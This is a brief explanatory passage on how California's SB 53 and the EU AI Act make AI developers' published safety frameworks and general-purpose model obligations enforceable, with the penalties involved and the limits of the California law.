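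The law has started to make some of AI developers' voluntary promises enforceable. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

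However, the California penalty is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, and the law lets developers choose their own thresholds. A developer can replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
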